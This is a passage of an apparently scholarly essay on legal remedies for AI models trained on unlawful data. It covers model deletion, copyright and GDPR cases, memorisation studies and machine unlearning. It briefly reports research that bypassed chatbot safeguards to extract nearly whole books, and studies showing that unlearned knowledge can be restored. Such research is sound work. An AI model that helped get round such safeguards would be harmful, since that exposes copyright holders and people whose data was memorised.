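The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also rules out some later requests for deletion. The authors and publishers gave up their claims over past training on the listed books, including any claim to an injunction. They kept their claims over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. If a Claude model reproduced a listed novel, the novel's copyright owner could still sue and, in principle, ask a court to order the model's destruction under section 503(b). The owners of another 1,802 works opted out and kept all their claims.

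### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, an appeals court took a less favourable view of training, though the system was a search engine, not a generative model. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. A contractor for Ross wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions graded by how well they answered it. The contractor used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions.

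In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair, partly because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. The court upheld a finding of infringement for 2,243 headnotes but did not address remedies.

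The decision in Thomson Reuters v. Ross helps copyright owners prove infringement, because it shows that training can infringe, but it may help them less with section 503(b). Ross's tool answered questions with passages from court opinions, which are not copyrighted, and could not write new text. The training memos contained copied headnotes, but the finished tool did not display them, so it would be hard to call the tool an article for reproducing headnotes. Thomson Reuters would probably need to use section 502, the Copyright Act's general power to issue injunctions, and persuade a judge that destroying the tool was a reasonable way to prevent further infringement.

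The question matters little in practice in this case, because Ross has gone out of business. On 2 December the court refused to rehear the appeal, and Ross's lawyers plan to go to the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

### Concord v. Anthropic

A ruling of 25 March 2025 comes closest to deciding whether to interfere with a finished generative model. Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO had sued Anthropic over its use of lyrics from at least 500 songs. They asked Judge Eumi Lee for a preliminary injunction to stop the company from using their lyrics in training until the case was decided.

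Lee refused the request because it was too broad and the publishers had not proved irreparable harm, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Wins Early Round in Music Publisher AI Copyright Case* (2025). The publishers had not made clear which songs they meant or whether Anthropic would have to retrain existing models. TechTarget quotes Lee as writing that retraining released models "could impose unforeseeable costs on Anthropic".

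The ruling leaves open whether a court would order deletion after a full trial. A preliminary injunction is harder to justify because the plaintiff has not yet won. The ruling does suggest that a plaintiff should identify the works and the models precisely. The publishers' difficulty in showing irreparable harm could also recur at the end of a case, especially now that developers pay for licences to use text and music. A market price makes it easier to argue that money would be enough to compensate the plaintiff.

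### British and German copyright law

The English and German courts that disagreed about whether a model is a copy ruled within a week of each other in November 2025.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained partly on photographs belonging to Getty Images. Getty dropped its claim over the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible object such as a model could be an infringing copy, but held that this one was not. Training on Getty's photographs had changed the model's weights, but the weights had never stored the photographs. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

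In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November a regional court in Munich held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as probabilities spread over many parameters. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, did not cover lasting copies inside a model. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement and pay damages. OpenAI could still appeal.

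The rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA had shown the Munich court that the model output the lyrics, while Getty's case in London did not depend on proving that the model had memorised particular photographs. Smith's reasoning might allow a different result if an owner could show that a model stored a work, but Smith did not have to decide that.

Neither court ordered anyone to destroy a model, but whether a court could do so depends on whether the model counts as an infringing copy. German law lets a copyright owner demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless that would be disproportionate. British courts can order an infringer to hand over infringing copies and can then have them destroyed. If the Munich court is right, the German rule could apply to a model that has memorised a song. The British rule does not apply to Stable Diffusion under Smith's ruling.

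### The GDPR

The GDPR is the European Union's main data protection law. Under Article 58, national authorities can order a company to erase personal data or to bring its handling of the data into line with the law, and they can ban that handling. Article 58 does not mention models. An authority must normally find that a model contains personal data before it can order the model erased.

In 2023 guidance, the Danish data protection authority described a model as the result of handling personal data, not as personal data itself. Hamburg's authority reached the same conclusion about language models in a 2024 discussion paper. A language model breaks names and sentences into small fragments and stores mathematical relations between them, so in Hamburg's view it keeps no record about an identifiable person. On this view, a person could ask the operator to correct or suppress an output but could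 not demand changes to the model, and unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected this as a general rule in *Opinion 28/2024* and called for each model to be assessed individually. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from the model or that a user could obtain it through ordinary queries, even by accident. The assessment must cover every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to imitate a particular person's voice, for instance, is not anonymous.

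The board also stated that authorities can order deletion. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, the authorities may impose a fine, temporarily restrict use, or order the erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, they may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. They can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

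The opinion is not binding, but if a national authority departs from it, the board can issue a binding decision on the dispute. The Hamburg view is therefore a weak basis for a company's plans, although it may be correct for many individual models.

Under the opinion, a developer could also keep a model it trained unlawfully by making it truly anonymous. The GDPR would then no longer apply to the model's use, and the earlier violation should not affect that use, though the developer could still be fined for the training. The FTC's standard clause would require a company to delete a model developed from unlawful data even if the company had made it anonymous.

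The Irish authority, which had asked for the opinion, had recently accepted a weaker remedy in its own case against the social network X. In 2024 X agreed to stop using certain European users' posts to train its Grok models, but the agreement did not remove Grok from the market.

### Does a model contain its training data?

US law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive a work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A model that has memorised a novel fits that definition reasonably well, even though nobody can point to the novel in its weights, just as nobody can hear a song by looking at the numbers in a music file.

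The better objection is that a music file always plays the same song, while a model produces a given text only sometimes and only after a suitable prompt. A long prompt may also supply much of the text. Researchers address this by calculating the probability that a model, given a short passage from a book, will continue it with exactly the words that follow.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely a model is to reproduce passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words). If a model gave each correct token a probability of one half, the probability of the whole passage would be 0.5 to the power 50, or about one in a quadrillion. To produce the passage half the time, the model must give each correct token an average probability of almost 99 per cent. Such a result is very hard to explain by chance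 or by a general ability to imitate style.

Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, but by this stricter measure it had memorised 42 per cent of it. An older Llama model of similar size had memorised only about 4 per cent. The researchers found far less memorisation of most other books they tested. In the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the evidence was that Llama could not produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

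Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered these shares of the text almost word for word:

| Model | Share recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
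| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and its low figure may reflect the refusal more than the contents of its weights. The difference matters in law because a good filter is a strong defence if a court asks what the public can obtain from the service, but irrelevant if it asks what the weights contain, as the Munich court did.

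Image models seem to memorise a smaller share of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion to look for copies of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training set. They found about a hundred near-copies. Smith's description of the model is therefore probably right for a typical Getty photograph, but it would be wrong for a few heavily duplicated images.

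Models can also reproduce personal data. Wilf-Townsend cites a 2023 experiment in which Google researchers and others extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT, some of which included names and addresses. Models memorise repeated text more readily than text that appears once in their training data, so they are more likely to retain a celebrity's biography than a private person's address. But an authority applying the European board's test cannot assume that a model has not retained the address.

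Copyright owners therefore have to prove memorisation one work at a time, and one novelist's success does little to help another. The gym chain's members would find this approach even harder, because they would have to show that an attacker could reconstruct their faces from the lock company's model or otherwise link its contents to them.

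## Deciding whether deletion is proportionate

A judge who has the power to order a model destroyed must still decide whether the wrong justifies it. The most detailed guide is a test that Wilf-Townsend built from the principles courts already use for injunctions. Under this test, the judge weighs how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer, and whether a milder remedy would work. Supporters of broad deletion orders reply that companies will go on breaking the law if they can keep most of what they gain by it.

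### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item in the training data is enough to require deletion of the whole model. The rule probably caused no injustice in the early cases, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialised tools that seem to have derived most or all of their value from data the companies had obtained by deception.

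With large language models, by contrast, unlawfully used data may be a tiny share of the training set. Shakespeare's complete works contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens at the usual rate of 100 tokens to 75 words. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009 per cent of its training data. If training on the plays had been unlawful, GPT-4 would have to be deleted under the FTC's wording, although it could have learned to write software and translate documents about as well without them. A single unlawful blog post of 500 words, roughly one in every 20 billion training tokens, would have the same effect. Wilf-Townsend argues that nobody would sensibly invest in such models under that rule, even if the models did society far more good than harm.

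No court or agency has destroyed a large language model over a trivial amount of data. The FTC could choose not to seek deletion in such a case, and a judge could refuse it under the four-factor test for injunctions. The objection would matter most if legislators or regulators copied the FTC's wording into a rule that removed that discretion.

### The test step by step

The judge starts with a rough estimate of what the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. Precision is often unnecessary. For example, nobody can say exactly how much John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* contributed to GPT-4, assuming OpenAI trained on it, but it was clearly not a large fraction. If the unlawful data supplied most of a model's value, Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion is probably appropriate and the judge may not need to go further.

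Fine-tuning makes the estimate harder. Suppose a company fine-tunes a lawful general model on stolen medical records. The finished product depends on both, so it is unclear how much of its value comes from each. A judge could often avoid the question by ordering the company to destroy only the fine-tuned version.

If the unlawful data supplied only a small part of the model's value, the judge considers how blameworthy the company was. A knowing or repeated violation can justify a penalty that would otherwise be too harsh. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Amazon's Alexa service. According to the FTC, Amazon discovered several times over a period of years that it was not deleting location data when customers asked, and each time it failed to fix the problem. A developer that reasonably trusted a supplier's description of a dataset deserves more leniency, because training data often passes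 through several companies, nobody can check the origin of every item, and courts are still working out what the law allows.

The judge then compares the harm to the plaintiff from keeping the model with the harm to the company from deleting it. Here Wilf-Townsend draws on disputes over buildings that cross a boundary. If part of a large building stands on a neighbour's land, the neighbour can normally have that part removed. But courts have usually let the building stand if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and the builder made an honest mistake, though the builder may have to buy the strip of land. Similarly, someone who mistakenly takes another person's timber and makes something from it can often keep the result and pay for the timber. Courts are much less forgiving of someone who knew the timber wasn't theirs.

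By analogy, there is a strong case for sparing a model if four things are true:

1. The unlawful data was a small and not especially valuable part of the whole.
2. The company did not know about the data or had no reason to doubt that it was lawful.
3. Retraining without the data would be extremely expensive.
4. The model will do the plaintiff little further harm.

A failure on the fourth point can outweigh the rest. If a model keeps revealing private facts about someone and nobody can stop it, the judge may have good reason to order deletion even against an innocent developer. The company also starts at a disadvantage in this comparison because it has broken the law.

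The comparison with land has limits. Nobody can mark out the unlawful part of a neural network the way a surveyor can measure how far a wall crosses a boundary. Also, a building usually intrudes on one neighbour, while a model's developer may have taken a little from each of millions of people. If a building stood entirely on narrow strips belonging to a thousand neighbours, it would be absurd to excuse the builder because each strip was small. To address this problem, Wilf-Townsend recommends class actions, in which many people sue together, so that the court can weigh their combined losses.

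The judge should also consider people outside the lawsuit. Other businesses may depend on the model, or it may have scientific or medical uses, but it may also be violating the privacy of people who have not sued. Christina Lee, whose work Kaminski reviews in Jotwell, warns that deletion often has little effect on the wrongdoer, who may be elsewhere in the supply chain. The burden may fall instead on innocent companies that have adapted the model.

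Last, the judge asks whether a narrower order would be enough. Depending on the harm, the company could filter the model's outputs, train it further, try machine unlearning or pay for a compulsory licence. These measures may only partly work, and a court may lack the expertise to supervise them. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion will sometimes be preferable simply because it is easier to administer.

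In the lock company's case, a filter would be useless, because the gym members object to how the company built the model, not to its output. Much would depend on whether the company knew that the members had not consented. It would also matter how hard the model was to replace. If the company could train a comparable model on its 900,000 lawful photographs within a few weeks, deletion would be a modest burden, as long as the judge gave it time to update the cameras before tenants were locked out.

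### Hold-up in private lawsuits

A private plaintiff may find the threat of deletion more useful than deletion itself. Suppose a developer's unlawful use of a blog post has cost the blogger $1,000, and a court will order the developer to destroy a $500 million model unless the two sides settle. The developer would rather pay the blogger millions than lose the model. It would then face the same demand from other bloggers whose posts it had used unlawfully.

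Economists and lawyers call this a hold-up problem. Wilf-Townsend compares it to a tax on the developer's continued existence, at a rate that need not be related to the harm. The prospect of a huge settlement also encourages people to bring weak claims.

Such a settlement can be fair. If the plaintiff's data supplied most of the model's value, it seems right for the plaintiff to receive much of that value, but if the data supplied almost nothing, the settlement is a windfall. The Colorado Supreme Court warned of this danger in a 1951 case about a building, saying that a court "should not become a party to extortion".

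A plaintiff's leverage depends on how likely the judge is to order deletion, but even a 1 per cent chance of losing a $500 million model is an expected loss of $5 million, 5,000 times the blogger's harm. Courts therefore need to refuse disproportionate requests predictably, not just most of the time, so that developers can safely reject such demands.

### The case for taking the whole model

Supporters of deletion see its severity as an advantage. Hutson and Winters, in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2024), argue that businesses that cause algorithmic harm should lose significant portions of their AI work, including datasets, algorithms and models. In passages that Wilf-Townsend quotes, they defend "strict and punitive enforcement" and argue that deletion would discourage reckless data collection and make companies account for their datasets. They also think it would reduce technology companies'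 advantage over regulators in information and power. This last point is a serious reply to the demand for proportionality, because the company usually knows far more than the regulator about what the unlawful data contributed.

Tiffany Li, who has suggested making model deletion an individual privacy right, similarly expects the higher risk to make companies more careful with data. Li accepts that deletion could hurt smaller companies and discourage innovation. According to DataEthics.eu's *Deceptive data practices can lead to AI model destruction*, Li also acknowledges that destroying a model does not correct harm victims have already suffered.

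Supporters of deletion also doubt that fines alone would be enough. In *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, quoted by Wilf-Townsend, Goland argues that even the FTC's massive fines had "generally proved to be ineffective in addressing privacy concerns".

Utsunomiya and colleagues explain that a company that trains a model unlawfully saves the cost of obtaining the data lawfully and reaches the market sooner. Deleting the data afterwards doesn't undo either gain. If companies only have to delete data when they are caught, and the expected penalty is lower than the price of a licence, breaking the law becomes a rational business strategy.

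They also argue that the amount of data is a poor guide to its value. Research on data valuation suggests that models depend disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality material, such as professional journalism and carefully chosen books. The Shakespeare figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because his 0.000009 per cent share of the tokens may not be his share of the value. Wilf-Townsend's better argument is that GPT-4's most useful abilities would be almost as good without Shakespeare.

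Utsunomiya and colleagues make a convincing case that deleting the data is not enough, but a weaker one for destroying the model. They assume that training on copyrighted works without permission is infringement, a premise Judge Alsup rejected in the Anthropic case. The precedents they cite on wrongful gains also support narrower remedies. Under *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), an infringer gives up only the profits attributable to the infringement. In *Integrated Cash Management Services v. Digital Transactions* (1990), the court approved an injunction to cancel a head start gained by misusing trade secrets. A court can cancel a head start by temporarily suspending a product.

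### An invented example of deterrence

A company that cares only about money will break the law if its gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If regulators catch one violation in ten, the penalty must therefore be at least ten times the gain to deter the company.

| Share of value from unlawful data | Company's gain | Penalty needed | Effect of deletion, if it costs $500 million |
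|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 million | $100 million | Five times too harsh |
| 10% | $50 million | $500 million | Exactly enough |
| 50% | $250 million | $2.5 billion | Too mild, at a fifth of the penalty needed |

Deletion is exactly the right size of penalty only if the unlawful share of the value equals the chance of getting caught. The first row supports Wilf-Townsend, who accepts that penalties may exceed the harm when many offenders escape but insists that they must still bear some relation to it. The last row supports the other side, and even suggests that the FTC should have combined deletion with a fine in a case like Everalbum's.

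However, the table probably overstates the cost of deletion. In the first row, the company could train a lawful replacement worth $490 million. If retraining and lost sales came to $60 million, deletion would cost the company $70 million, which is less than the $100 million needed to deter it. A judge should give more weight to the cost of replacing a model than to its market value. That cost may be low for a small face-recognition model, but it is very high for a leading language model, so Wilf-Townsend's objection still largely holds. A small company might also run out of money before it finished retraining.

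The example also bases the penalty on the company's gain. If the judge based it on the harm instead, and the unlawful data had done $1 million of harm, the penalty would be $10 million and deletion would look fifty times too harsh. But a company that stood to gain $10 million would break the law, because its expected penalty would be only $1 million. Some economists would call that violation efficient, since the gain is larger than the harm. Utsunomiya and colleagues reject this reasoning for training data. It is particularly unattractive in privacy cases, where consent is required so that people can refuse even if their data would be very profitable.

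### Measuring what the data contributed

Kaminski objects in Jotwell that estimating how much the data contributed to a model's value could undo some of deletion's central benefits, including that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation. Wilf-Townsend's answer, that a rough estimate is enough, works when the data contributed very little, as with a single novel in GPT-4, or a great deal, as with Cambridge Analytica's personality scores. It works less well between these extremes, partly because "contribution" can mean different things.

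In another invented example, the lock company's model recognises 80 per cent of faces when trained on a public dataset. Adding either the gym photographs or a set of licensed photographs raises this to 95 per cent, and adding both raises it to 96 per cent. Removing the gym photographs from the full training set would therefore lower the recognition rate by only one percentage point. But if the company had added them before the licensed ones, they would have contributed 15 points. The Shapley value, a method researchers use to value data, averages a dataset's contribution over every order in which the company could have added the data. Here it gives the gym photographs 8 points, or half the total improvement.

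The one-point figure measures how much the company gained over using only lawful data, so it suits a penalty based on gain. The Shapley value divides the credit among all the sources. If many sources overlap, removing any one of them may make almost no difference, even though removing all of them would make the model useless. The judge therefore has to decide which legal question to ask before an expert can calculate the answer.

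The calculation can be expensive too. Experts could retrain a small face-recognition model without the disputed photographs and measure the change in accuracy. Retraining a leading language model could cost nearly as much as the deletion order the judge hopes to avoid, so they would have to estimate the change. They would then have to put a monetary value on the difference, which may vary by customer. A one-point improvement in a face-recognition lock's accuracy might be worth nothing to a landlord but determine whether an airport buys it.

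Courts can manage some of this uncertainty by deciding who has to prove what. As *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* notes, US copyright law makes the infringer prove which profits did not come from the infringement. If judges applied a similar rule to deletion, the company would have to show that the unlawful data contributed little. This seems fair, because the company controls the training records. The plaintiff would not have to calculate exactly how much the data contributed, and a company that had kept no records would be more likely to lose its model.

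### Fines, royalties and head-start injunctions

In theory, a fine could deter as well as deletion, because a large enough fine would make a company prefer to delete the model, as Wilf-Townsend points out. But there is no particular reason to expect existing damages to be that large, and a company that has paid them can usually keep using the model. The FTC's financial powers are very limited, and Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have been developing deletion to replace powers the agency had lost. In FTC cases, the practical alternative to deletion may therefore be a very weak remedy. That is a good argument for giving the agency better financial penalties, but a judge has to choose among the remedies that exist now.

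Royalties work best for people who are willing to sell. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* suggests that a court could order a continuing royalty for the use of an infringing model when a permanent injunction would be disproportionate. Wilf-Townsend considers a fee for each output that closely resembles the plaintiff's work, which would give the developer a reason to reduce such outputs by whatever technical means worked best. But the court would need a reliable way to count these outputs, and would have to decide how similar a text must be to incur the fee, such as 80 or 90 per cent identical.

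A royalty at the market price also does little to deter violations. If regulators catch one company in ten, lawbreakers will on average pay a tenth of what honest competitors pay. Wilf-Townsend therefore suggests that courts could set the fee above the plaintiff's loss. Even a high fee would be a poor remedy for the gym members, who would in effect have to sell the use of their faces at a price a judge chose.

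A head-start injunction, an idea from trade secret law, bars a company from using a model for as long as it would have taken to develop the model lawfully. If the lock company would have needed eight months to find 100,000 willing volunteers, it would have to stop using the model for eight months. The judge would not have to estimate what the model is worth, and a mistaken order would do less lasting damage than a mistaken deletion because the weights would survive.

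After the eight-month suspension, the company could use the gym members' faces again. It would also lose only the advantage it had gained, which is too little to deter violations that usually go unnoticed. A court could add a fine or lengthen the suspension, but in a fast-moving market a long suspension may destroy most of a model's commercial value anyway.

*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* would allow destroying a model only in cases such as wilful and continued infringement, or when nobody can remove the infringing material's influence from the model. The second condition could cover most neural networks unless engineers can reliably remove the influence of specific data.

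## Removing the influence of unlawful data instead of the model

Engineers can reliably remove the influence of specific data by training a new model without it. Methods that need less computation either require preparation before training starts or give much weaker assurance that the influence is gone. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) sorts the options by when the developer has to act. The researchers, then at Amazon's cloud computing business, use "disgorgement" to mean removing the effects of improperly used data, which need not involve destroying the model.

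| When the developer acts | Method | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive (after training) | Retraining from scratch | The data had no influence on the new model |
| Reactive (after training) | Approximate unlearning | The remaining influence is probably small |
| Proactive (training allows for later removal) | Separate sub-models for separate parts of the data | The data has no influence once the affected parts are gone |
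| Preemptive (training limits influence from the start) | Differential privacy | No small set of records ever had much influence |
| Preemptive (training limits influence from the start) | Dataset emulation | The final model never saw the original data |

Filters on a model's outputs fall outside this scheme because they leave the model as it was.

### What exact and approximate methods promise

Training is partly random, so training twice on the same data produces slightly different weights. Definitions of unlearning therefore compare the probabilities of the models that could result from unlearning with those from training without the unlawful data. Unlearning is exact if the two probabilities are equal for every possible model.

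*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) gives a standard definition of approximate unlearning. Let *P* be the probability that training without the data yields a model with some property, and *Q* the probability that unlearning does. For every property, *P* must be no more than e^ε × *Q* + δ, and *Q* no more than e^ε × *P* + δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, any property is at most about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other.

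That would be a useful promise to a court, but hard to check. Comparing the two ranges directly would mean training many models, which is infeasible for large ones. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as whether the model still answers questions about the data. For most large models, a claim of approximate unlearning rests on such tests rather than a proof.

Even perfectly removing the data's influence may disappoint the people who asked for it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. If the lock company perfectly untrained the gym photographs, its locks would still recognise most gym members, because the model could learn to compare faces from the other 900,000 pictures. Untraining would therefore resolve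 the complaint that the company used the photographs without consent, but not a member's objection to face recognition altogether.

### Retraining

An order to retrain is in effect a deletion order that allows time to build a replacement, since the developer must delete the old model once the new one is ready. The lock company could comply within weeks, but the new model would produce different lists of numbers for the same face. The lists on record for existing tenants would no longer match, so the company would have to make new ones.

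Achille and colleagues warn of this kind of incompatibility and conclude that retraining would make most large systems "essentially unusable". They are describing a company that retrains after every removal request. A court would normally order retraining once, and could let the company wait for its next planned model if the harm in the meantime was small. Their objection is weaker against such an order, although retraining a leading language model would still be expensive.

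### Training in separable parts

A developer can reduce the retraining needed to remove records later by splitting the training data into parts called shards. The best-known version, SISA, trains a separate sub-model on each shard and combines their outputs. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard contained it.

With 20 equal shards, one bad record means retraining 5 per cent of the system. The saving shrinks quickly if there are more bad records and they lie in random places. Each record misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so *k* records all miss it with probability 0.95 to the power *k*. The expected share of the system to retrain is 1 minus that number:

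| Bad records, scattered at random | Expected share to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

If the lock company had mixed its 100,000 gym photographs with the rest, they would therefore be in every shard. But if it had sorted its million photographs by source, the gym photographs would fill two of the 20 shards, and the company could immediately drop the two sub-models trained on them without retraining the others.

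Sorting by source has a drawback, because a sub-model trained on one kind of data tends to be biased towards it, as Achille and colleagues point out. A sub-model trained only on gym members may do badly with everyone else. Using more shards does not solve the problem either. With 1,000 shards, 50 scattered records would affect only about 5 per cent of the system, but each sub-model would learn from just 1,000 photographs. In Achille and colleagues' experiments, sharding cut the work of a removal to as little as 0.3 per cent of full retraining, but increased errors.

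The trade-off can be small for image models. *Forget Me Not?*, a law review article on unlearning and privacy by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, describes a system called ARCANE that sorts data by what it depicts. ARCANE cut removal time from almost 45 minutes to about three minutes, and accuracy on the remaining categories fell by less than one percentage point.

Language models are a harder case. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers examine the legal uses of unlearning. They note that developers cannot divide a model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B into separable parts after training it, and that these methods are very expensive at that scale. A court could require sharding in a replacement model, but sharding could not save the existing one.

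### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record can noticeably change the resulting model. This limit is mathematically proven and uses the same ε and δ as approximate unlearning. With an ε of 0.1, the model would be almost the same whether or not it was trained on a particular photograph, so there would be little influence to remove.

The guarantee weakens as the group of records grows, because ε grows in proportion to the group's size. For 100 photographs, ε would be 10, which would allow some results to be up to 22,000 times as likely with the photographs as without them. For the gym chain's 100,000 photographs, the guarantee would be meaningless. Noise also makes models worse at rare tasks and for under-represented groups, because performance on both depends on a few influential examples.

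In dataset emulation, the developer replaces the original data with an artificial imitation and trains the final model only on that imitation. In a 2023 test by Achille and colleagues, a flower classifier trained this way was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent when trained on the real photographs. The researchers expected the method to improve.

Emulation has a more basic flaw as a remedy for unlawful data, because someone must first train a generator on the original data, and the imitation gets its value from that data. A company could keep what it gained while truthfully saying that its product was never trained on an unlawful record. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording would probably still cover the product.

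### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Approximate unlearning for language models usually involves extra training. In one common method, gradient ascent, engineers adjust the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, the reverse of ordinary training. They often train on other material at the same time to preserve the model's other abilities.

Removing the influence of unlawful data is attractive because it can take far less computing than training a model. Hutson and colleagues cite an attempt to remove the influence of the Harry Potter books from a language model with seven billion weights. It took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 such hours for the original training.

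Bogen and colleagues argue that most of these methods make certain outputs less likely, as a filter does, but do not remove data. The information may still be in the weights. If a law requires the removal of training data, suppressing outputs would probably not satisfy it.

Removing data from a model's training set does not guarantee that the model's outputs will no longer resemble or reveal that data. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse. A model that was not trained on a person's medical records may still infer their illness from what it learned about similar people and from details in the user's prompt.

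An experiment with text shows how much the definition of "the data" matters. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights and looked for 50-token passages that a model would complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

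Some of the surviving passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others were predictable, such as sequences of numbers. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model and found that much of the memorised text was software licences and other boilerplate. The 40 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of a novel would survive retraining, but it does show that a company must search for near-copies as well as for the files named in a complaint. Most approximate methods also fail to remove a sample's influence when similar samples remain in the training set, according to *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026).

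Output filters are the cheapest option and can sometimes be enough. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU, but the ruling did not necessarily require Google to erase the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues treat this as the closest precedent for suppressing what a model reveals. A filter has to be able to recognize what it blocks, so a company that wants to stop pictures of Spider-Man probably needs a filter trained on Spider-Man. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the filter.

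### Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

If approximate unlearning only hides information, a little more training might uncover it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this with a Llama 2 model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it forget ten of the authors until it no longer gave their names. Then they trained it further on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other covered the names of different authors, in sentences built like the forgotten ones.

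When the names had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of them, while the second restored them after only a few updates. With another unlearning method, SCRUB, the second set restored the names completely. A company could therefore accidentally undo its own unlearning through ordinary updates that contain nothing unlawful.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied another family of methods and found that a few samples related to the forgotten subject fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. The two studies differ on which data are risky, but in both, a small amount of such data was enough to restore the knowledge.

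Deliberate attempts to restore unlearned knowledge are faster still. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model answered 64.8 per cent of a set of biology questions correctly before unlearning and 38.9 per cent afterwards. The researchers then trained it to regain the knowledge, and its score rose to 61.0 per cent after 25 steps and 64.5 per cent after 100. With their own newer unlearning method, the score was 44.5 per cent after 25 steps and 58.4 per cent after 100.

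Results like these are easy to overinterpret, because any capable model can learn a subject it has never seen. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) makes the necessary comparison, using a small model that recognises handwritten digits. A version retrained from scratch without the unwanted material reached 95 per cent accuracy on that material once the researchers refitted its last layer on data that included it. Fast relearning therefore did not prove that any influence of the material had survived removal.

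A second test did distinguish retraining from the approximate methods. The researchers used a simple formula to convert each model's internal features back into those of the original, then checked whether the forgotten ability returned. Accuracy on the forgotten material was 59 per cent for the retrained model and 84 to 97 per cent for six approximate methods. Four of those six had scored zero on that material in an ordinary test of outputs.

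The fair test is therefore to give the unlearned model and a retrained one the same further training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes earlier work that ran this test on image models, using harmless data for the further training. Most of the unlearned models recovered what they had forgotten, but the retrained model did not.

Some newer methods last longer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the best result. The study made a model forget facts on five topics, retaught it two of them and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered three correctly after 200 training steps and nine after 1,000. In the study's relearning tests, the score for a rival method designed to resist relearning went back up to 58 per cent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Most methods change the strongest patterns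 in a model's internal representations, and further training reverses those changes easily, while changes to weaker patterns are harder to undo.

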